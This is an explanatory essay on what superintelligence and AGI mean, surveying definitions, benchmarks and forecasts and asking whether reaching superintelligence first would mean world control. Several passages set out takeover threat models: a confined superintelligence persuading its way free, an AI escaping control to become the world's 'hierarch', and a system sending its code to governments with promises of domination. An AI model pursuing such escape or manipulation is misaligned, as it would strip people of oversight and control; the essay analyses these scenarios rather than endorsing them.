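# Superintelligence: what the word means, and whether reaching it would mean control of the world

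## The claim and the ideas behind it

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. As of October 2026, superintelligence is hypothetical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a theoretical possibility and suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

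The strongest form of the political claim about superintelligence is that whoever reaches it first controls the world. The argument is that science, weapons design, planning and persuasion all draw on intelligence, so whoever held a vastly superior intellect would pull ahead in all of them at once, faster than anyone else could respond. Rendall and colleagues attribute to several earlier writers the view that getting there first could let a state or non-state actor take over the world. They do not endorse this view outright, but they worry, among other things, that the mere possibility could set off an arms race between the United States and China, whether or not the view is correct.

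### From theory to slogan

In September 2026, during a dispute about slowing AI development, Donald Trump stated the claim briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) quotes the line. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that Trump also belittled Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

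Government bodies were already using this vocabulary. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) announced a strategy for "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". The White House also published remarks from an AI summit in which Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

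The slogan is an imprecise statement of the claim, though. Trump named AI, which already exists, while the theorists mean superintelligence, which has not been built. He also didn't specify what the winner would gain. "Wins" could refer to export markets, military superiority or command of the world, and a listener can agree with the first without believing the last. The slogan also assumes a race, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In January 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the statement half true because experts put the lead at a few months. Whether a few months could be decisive depends on how fast the technology advances as it approaches superintelligence, and on that point the slogan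 relies on a much older idea.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

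People quoting the passage often leave out that condition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, ends its quotation just before it. The omission matters because everything the builder stands to gain depends on the machine being docile. Good himself was not alarmist about the project, and he opened the paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

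In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed starting with a machine as bright as a small lizard and working up to the level of a baby, then of a baby Newton. The next step was to teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected science to then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". His guess for the date was 1978. The tone is playful, but the essay already links superhuman machines to a single, shared world authority.

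Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took a darker view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with describing the runaway process but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. These two arguments are in tension, because if the machine is nobody's tool, the winner of the race may never get to use the advantage it competed for.

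The modern sense of the word owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain outdoes them at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. By this definition, a large corporation or a great power is not a superintelligence, however much of the world it runs.

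Bostrom expected the military motive, profit and curiosity to keep development going even if people came to see superintelligence as a threat to human supremacy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he took up the question of whether the first to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination. He had not argued in the earlier paper that the first to build it would rule.

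Press accounts sometimes trace the word further back. Business Today, an Indian magazine, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first using it in the early 1950s, but it gives no source, and the attribution lacks support and is best dropped. The nearest text is an obituary memoir by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The word there is "singularity", which may be Ulam's own, and the subject is the pace of technical change in general. Vinge also read the passage as being about normal progress, not a superhuman intellect.

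### The intelligence explosion

Suppose engineers build an AI system that does AI research as well as they do. They run many copies of it around the clock, and the copies find a better design. The system built to that design is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and its successor finds the one after that sooner still. Bostrom added that faster chips make the same program think faster even if nobody has a new idea, and that engineers can copy a skill from one system into another, whereas every human student has to learn it afresh. Rendall and colleagues extend the loop to hardware, since AI might also design better chips and help to manufacture them in quantity, and they think AI coding agents arguably already show its early stages. But progress will slow down if improvements become harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them. Even if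 progress accelerated dramatically, it would at first produce only ideas, and sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything outside the laboratory.

Being first to superintelligence would matter most if there were an intelligence explosion, because a rival who started slightly behind could end up several generations of machines behind. If superintelligence arrived over decades, rivals could copy, buy or steal what the leader had, and states and societies would have time to adapt. Someone who expects superintelligence but doubts the explosion therefore has much less reason to think that whoever gets there first will run the world.

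### Capability, power and control

Capability, power and control are different things. A brilliant adviser whom no one listens to has capability. Given a problem, the files and some time, she will find a better answer than any of her colleagues. A mediocre official who commands an army has power, the ability to bring about outcomes even against resistance, because soldiers follow his orders. Neither of them controls the country. The official answers to a minister, other officers command other armies, and his own troops might refuse him. To be in control, he would have to settle the country's main affairs in a way that no combination of these people could undo.

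Definitions of superintelligence such as Good's and Bostrom's are only about capability. An argument that reaching superintelligence would mean control of the world therefore has to show how a superintelligence, or its owner, would use that capability to gain the necessary power.

I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that his machines would make useful political and economic suggestions. They would amount to an effective *deus ex machina*, he wrote, provided that the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The condition about boxes is a joke, but it makes the sound point that good advice changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it.

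The example of the ignored adviser has a weakness. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, and an adviser whom no one heeds lacks at least one of them. A superintelligent adviser would know which official to approach, when to speak and what that official wanted to hear. Vinge made much the same argument against the hope of keeping such a system locked up. If you were confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, you would in time come up with "helpful advice" that also set you free. On this view, a sufficiently capable system gains power wherever it has an audience. That may be right, but only if the audience keeps listening, and officials who knew they were dealing with a master persuader could limit what it was allowed to tell them or have a second adviser check its work.

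People who quickly conclude that superintelligence would bring control often rely on a comparison between humans and other animals. EA Forum's *Superintelligence*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes intelligence as the trait that let humans build a civilization and become the dominant species. This is plausible as history, but it compares species, and humans came to dominate as a large population that accumulated tools and institutions over many generations. Among humans, the cleverest individuals have seldom ruled. The comparison is stronger if a superintelligence is itself a population. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber humans, and a very large number of coordinated geniuses would be harder to ignore than a single adviser.

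### Who would be in control

"Whoever", in the slogan, could be a state, a company or the AI system itself, and the claim changes with each.

Trump clearly has a state in mind. A state already has an army, a territory and a tax base, so superintelligence would add to its existing power. To control the world, it would still have to overcome the other states, several of which have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe success as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy". In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, and the winner would become that authority. On this reading, the claim is a familiar kind of argument about arms races and decisive weapons.

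A company would start from a weaker position than a state. It might have the most capable system, but it would have no army, and its offices and data centres would stand on the territory of a government that can regulate or seize them. To control the world, it would first have to escape its own government's control or take over that government, quite possibly before the government understood what the company had built. Otherwise the government would take over the company's lead.

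If the controller is the AI system, the claim in its usual form fails, because whoever reached superintelligence first would then lose control of it and lose out along with everyone else. Vinge predicted this outcome, and Good meant his condition of docility to exclude it. Rendall and colleagues treat it as the new element in an old kind of contest and write that an AI system that escaped human control might "itself become the hierarch". The system would need aims of its own that led it to take power, which the other two readings do not require. It would also begin with no legal standing, territory or soldiers, and would have only what people had connected it to and what it could persuade them to do.

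In practice the three could be hard to tell apart. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which a superintelligence sends copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would have good reason to believe it had won.

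## What counts as artificial general intelligence

In 2024, the U.S.-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, a term that researchers define in several incompatible ways. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" scale, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technologies. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Most later definitions dropped the comparison with the brain, since it is easier to measure what a system can do than to establish how it does it. They still differ on which tasks count and which humans the system has to match.

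### Four families of definition

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether to measure work by tasks, hours or wages, whether to include physical labour, or which workers the system must outperform. A model that outperformed people at most office work could still fall well short of the definition if the work of builders, nurses and cooks counted. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

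Morris and colleagues see two problems with an economic test of AGI. Some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A system also creates economic value only once people use it, which the law or public opinion may prevent. For example, a system that diagnosed patients better than doctors would create no value in a country that banned its use. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not people use it.

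"Levels of AGI" grades systems by performance and breadth. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
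| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold |

A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other things less well. They think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's economic threshold is nearer to Exceptional.

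The scale lacks a test. Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tasks, and they hesitated to name the share a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because it takes only a few tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The scale also treats breadth crudely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that Morris and colleagues offer only "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in several steps.

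Writers can use "AGI" for quite different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues, writing about international relations, require it to match the most competent humans. A government could have AGI under the first definition and be years away from it under the second.

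Another approach borrows from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says an AGI must at least equal the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results and that guides the design of most modern IQ tests. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Each ability has parts that are tested separately. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules.

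| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

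Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They concede that equal weights are only one option and that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory would still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore requires adequate performance in every ability and averages the scores using a range of exponents. Lower exponents give more weight to the weakest scores. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 57%, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it zero because of its memory score.

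Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave money out of their definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They also leave out autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition does not make clear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. If it is, a model could score 100% and still fail OpenAI's test because it needed a person to set every task.

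François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distrusts benchmark scores in general. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that a benchmark measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. A student who has memorised ten thousand past exam questions may get full marks but struggle when the syllabus changes. On this view, the important measure is how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn anything that a person can learn, with no more experience or effort than the person would need.

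ARC-AGI-3, the current version, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

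### GPT-6 Astra under the four definitions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward between moves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that earlier work stays available. With those features on and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the standard harness.

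The two figures are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had played in the standard harness. TNW admits making the same comparison. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness understated what Sol could do. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

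OpenAI has a point if the question is whether a system counts as AGI. A person playing one of these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so a test that deletes the machine's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap she does not have. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. That is reasonable to want, but it does not follow from a definition based on how efficiently a system learns.

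By that definition, Astra comes close on this one kind of task. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning effort at maximum, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect. Astra is still much less energy-efficient than people. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, while ARC Prize estimates that electricity equivalent to a human brain's work on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

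ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, although Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model the best the organisation has ever tested on OpenAI's launch page. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and these games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. No finite set of games could establish that a system can learn *any* skill, so it is easier to show that a system fails Chollet's definition than to show that it meets it.

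The same result adds very little on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. They place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 points out of 10. If Astra were perfect there and otherwise no better than GPT-5, its total would rise from 57% to 60%. They might also discount how it got its higher score. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. Their main example is a model that relies on a very long working memory because it cannot store anything permanently. Keeping and condensing the history of a game looks like a workaround of this kind, and it does not show that Astra would remember the game next week. They score only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra may well have improved on other abilities, but success at ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence that it has.

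Astra fares better on the Levels scale, because Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the abilities essential to generality. Nobody has prior skill at an unfamiliar game, so ordinary members of the public are a fair comparison group, and Astra beat the median player in nearly every game. That supports a rating of at least Competent for learning games. A rating of Competent AGI is plausible but unproven, because it requires the same standard on most cognitive tasks, and the measurements needed to settle that do not exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels scale, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

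Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have almost no bearing on whether a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because nobody pays people to play these games. OpenAI advertises Astra as the world's best model at using a computer, but the charter's definition compares AI with workers, and a model can outperform its competitors and still be worse at bookkeeping than the average bookkeeper. Astra has therefore nearly passed one test of AGI, within a small domain, and made at most slight progress on the other.

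### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some academics think AI already has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

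Chen and colleagues judge machines roughly as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Johnson, in the University of California's account, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy, enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning it. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine when almost no human reaches it.

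That last step is sound, and it exposes a double standard in some sceptical arguments. The choice of evidence is weaker. Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions favour the abilities in which language models are strongest. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories. Chen and colleagues could answer that people with severe amnesia may keep a normal IQ, and nobody denies that they have general intelligence. But such a person couldn't hold down most jobs, so this answer helps only if the definition of general intelligence is psychological rather than economic.

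*Nature* also published replies. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) objects that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching instead of real cognition. A related objection is that humans and language models should not be compared by their outputs as if both were equally mysterious, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. These replies have force if "intelligence" refers to a process. They have little force against Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by capabilities precisely to avoid that dispute, and they matter even less to someone who wants to know whether a rival state's AI can design weapons.

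*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the boldest denial, arguing that AGI is impossible because engineers would have to model systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual answer is that brains are physical systems, and that computers can in principle simulate any physical system. The essay replies that this establishes nothing. But even if no computer can reproduce a mind, a computer might not need to reproduce one to do what minds do. Deep Blue won at chess without playing as people do. An argument that AGI is impossible also has to show that computers cannot get the same results by another method.

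Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, rejects the term "artificial general intelligence". He argues that no intelligence, including human intelligence, is general. In his view, people are good at what their bodies and surroundings have required of them, and they believe themselves general only because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve. In a passage quoted by *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues call this position "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from how people discuss AI.

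LeCun's objection that human intelligence is not universal has a mathematical version. Genewein and colleagues describe the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score could not run on any real computer. Humans fall far short of that score, so LeCun is right that they are not universal. But the four families of definition above require only that a machine cover the range of human abilities, however uneven that range is. LeCun's objection is a good reason to prefer the phrase "human-level AI", which he has favoured himself, but it has no bearing on whether machines can reach that level.

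### Forecasts by definition

Public forecasts for "AGI" differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had two such questions open in July 2026. Users expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Users expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To qualify for that, a system has to pass a harder Turing test with images and sound, score highly on broad tests of knowledge and programming, and have the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

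*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set a much higher bar for AGI, requiring it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, so her even-odds date would be later than 2050.

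The forecasts of 2028, 2032 and 2050 do not contradict one another. Someone could expect a machine that passes a handful of tests in 2028, one that also builds model cars in 2032, and one that beats top professionals at every office job in 2050. It is also not obvious in advance which definition is harder to meet. The Metaculus system must handle physical objects, which the institute's AGI does not have to do, but it could be hopeless at most professions.

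Definitions don't explain all of the gap, since an expert panel and an internet crowd might disagree about the same question. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that gives a cleaner comparison because it put different wordings to the same population. The 2,778 AI experts surveyed gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and even odds that machines would be able to take over every human occupation completely by 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably fill every occupation, so the difference in meaning is far too small to explain a 69-year difference in dates. The wording itself seems to have changed the answers, which is a reason to be suspicious of any single date, including those that politicians use to argue for a race.

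### What AGI would mean for superintelligence

The distance from AGI to superintelligence depends on where AGI begins. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at the median adult, so a system that had just reached it would still have to surpass the upper half of human talent to reach the top of the Levels scale, where Morris and colleagues place superintelligence. The distance would be much shorter under the definition Rendall and colleagues use, which starts at the most competent humans. Under either definition, the first AGI would be uneven. Current models are already superhuman at some things, so Genewein and colleagues expect that a model whose weakest abilities matched the median adult's would be superhuman at many tasks.

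An operator could run many copies of an AGI, but it is unclear whether together they would be superintelligent. A million people of median ability might run a tax office very well but never prove a great theorem. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond AGI: more computing power, new designs, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves its own successors. They doubt that progress would stop near the human level, at least for collectives, but leave open whether bottlenecks along these routes would be negligible or substantial.

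The last route, Good's intelligence explosion, requires an AI that can design better AI, an ability that most definitions of AGI do not include. A well-educated adult cannot design a frontier AI system, and Hendrycks and colleagues purposely leave specialised professional knowledge out of their test. A model could therefore score 100% on their scale and still be unable to start an intelligence explosion. They use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human help, and this is the system they think could lead to superintelligence.

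AGI would not automatically be independent or influential. Morris and colleagues note that a developer could build AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that to transform society, a general technology also has to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and give rise to complementary inventions, all of which can take a long time after the laboratory has finished its work.

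Some of the capabilities that worry governments might arrive before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list types of AI that could come before or after it, including "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or defence networks, and "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens. A state with either could seriously threaten its rivals, even if the system met none of the definitions of AGI given here.

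## Superintelligence defined by performance

Definitions of superintelligence require a machine to go well beyond the ordinary or expert human ability that definitions of AGI use as a benchmark. Most writers start from Bostrom's 2014 book, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this wording in a table of rival definitions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition but regard this general one as the least controversial. It may be less controversial partly because it is vague where an argument about control needs it to be exact.

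### Bostrom's definition, phrase by phrase

"Greatly exceeds" requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. A player who wins 55 games in 100 against the world chess champion is better than the champion but doesn't greatly exceed him, and most domains have no equivalent of a chess rating to measure the difference. Genewein and colleagues include one figure in their version by saying the system should also finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They add that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Such breadth can itself be superhuman, since no person is a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and topologist at once.

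"Cognitive performance" covers the results of thinking, whatever does the thinking. EA Forum allows for a biological superintelligence produced by genetic engineering. The phrase does not require consciousness, good values or independence, and it doesn't mention power, which some other writers include in their definitions of superintelligence.

"Virtually all domains of interest" excludes machines that excel at only one thing, but "virtually" allows unspecified exceptions. A defence ministry would worry much less about a superintelligence that was poor at guessing people's intentions, but no less about one that wrote bad poetry. Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) allows no exceptions, describing a system that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. Roussel and colleagues narrow the field to "economically relevant domains", which leaves it unclear whether diplomacy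 and war count.

The definition is also vague about which humans the system has to exceed. Bostrom's 1998 version referred to the best human brains, while the 2014 version has only "humans". The EA Forum's entry has "any human", which fits the earlier wording and is probably what Bostrom meant. Either way, the comparison is with individual people.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

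Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, only faster. In Bostrom's example, a human mind copied into a computer and run at 10,000 times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, eight hours of reading would take about three seconds. Four hours would allow 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep, and a full day would allow about 27 years.

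To that mind, the rest of the world would seem extremely slow. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, which would feel like more than an hour. Waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like nearly two centuries. The mind's speed would therefore help most in mathematics, programming and planning, and least in work that depends on experiments or on other people's decisions.

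Bostrom bases his case that machines could think this fast on hardware speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he says electronic components operate ten million times faster than neurons and communicate with each other about two million times faster. Speed of thought also depends on how many operations a thought takes, so these figures don't measure it directly.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. It suits work that can be divided into parts. Looking up a fact on the internet, an example from *Superintelligence 5*, doesn't divide well. A person working ten times faster finds the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side are only a bit quicker than one.

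Human organisations also can't duplicate their best members, whereas an AI company can run multiple copies of any model it has trained. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of outside physicists accepted the proof in November. The proof builds on very complicated work that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans", the job would have been finished by the 1990s.

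A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Vinge illustrated the difference between speed and quality by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from living a thousand years as a dog.

Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the other two. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a better one. In his terms, the three have the same "indirect reach" but different "direct reach". That is plausible, but developing another form would take time, which rivals could also use.

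### One expert, all experts, or everyone together

The argument that superintelligence would mean control of the world holds only if a superintelligence could defeat organised opposition. How much a definition supports that claim depends on whom it requires the system to outperform.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the "Levels of AGI" table, whose top level, "Artificial Superintelligence", requires a general system to outperform 100% of humans. The scale compares the system with people individually and doesn't specify a margin. A system slightly better than the best human at each task would therefore reach the top level without meeting Bostrom's definition.

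The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human or all of them working together. The first reading is more natural, but the second describes a far more powerful machine, and a signatory could have had either in mind.

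Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working at a computer, so it could order materials or direct experiments. His phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" refers to millions of copies of this model running at once. He has also used a lower standard. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Amodei spoke in January 2025 of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things".

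Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Such a group is roughly the size of an entire research field or a large corporation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and describes intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can" perform, though it does not require the system to be superior at everything.

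| Definition | Whom the system must outperform | On what | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Individual humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Great |
| Levels of AGI, top level | Every human, one at a time | Most cognitive tasks | Any |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans", separately or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
| Amodei | A Nobel Prize winner, for each copy | Most relevant fields | Any |
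| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliable, and about ten times faster |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Any collection of humans | Some intellectual feats | Beyond human reach |

Outperforming individual people is weak evidence that a system could control the world, because individuals don't fight wars or run economies on their own. No individual could have built the atomic bomb alone. Groups don't always outperform individuals, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

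Even the demanding standard of Genewein and colleagues is lower than the control argument needs. A threatened government could call on far more than tens of thousands of people, and it would have its own AI. Genewein and colleagues had good reason to fix the technology at 2010, because otherwise the human team could build a superintelligence and let it do the work. But in a real contest, the opposition would have the second-best AI in the world, and none of these definitions compares the system with opponents equipped that way. On the other hand, humanity has never acted as one well-coordinated team, so a superintelligence would have to overcome only the opposition that actually formed, which might be divided or late.

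### The Legg–Hutter measure

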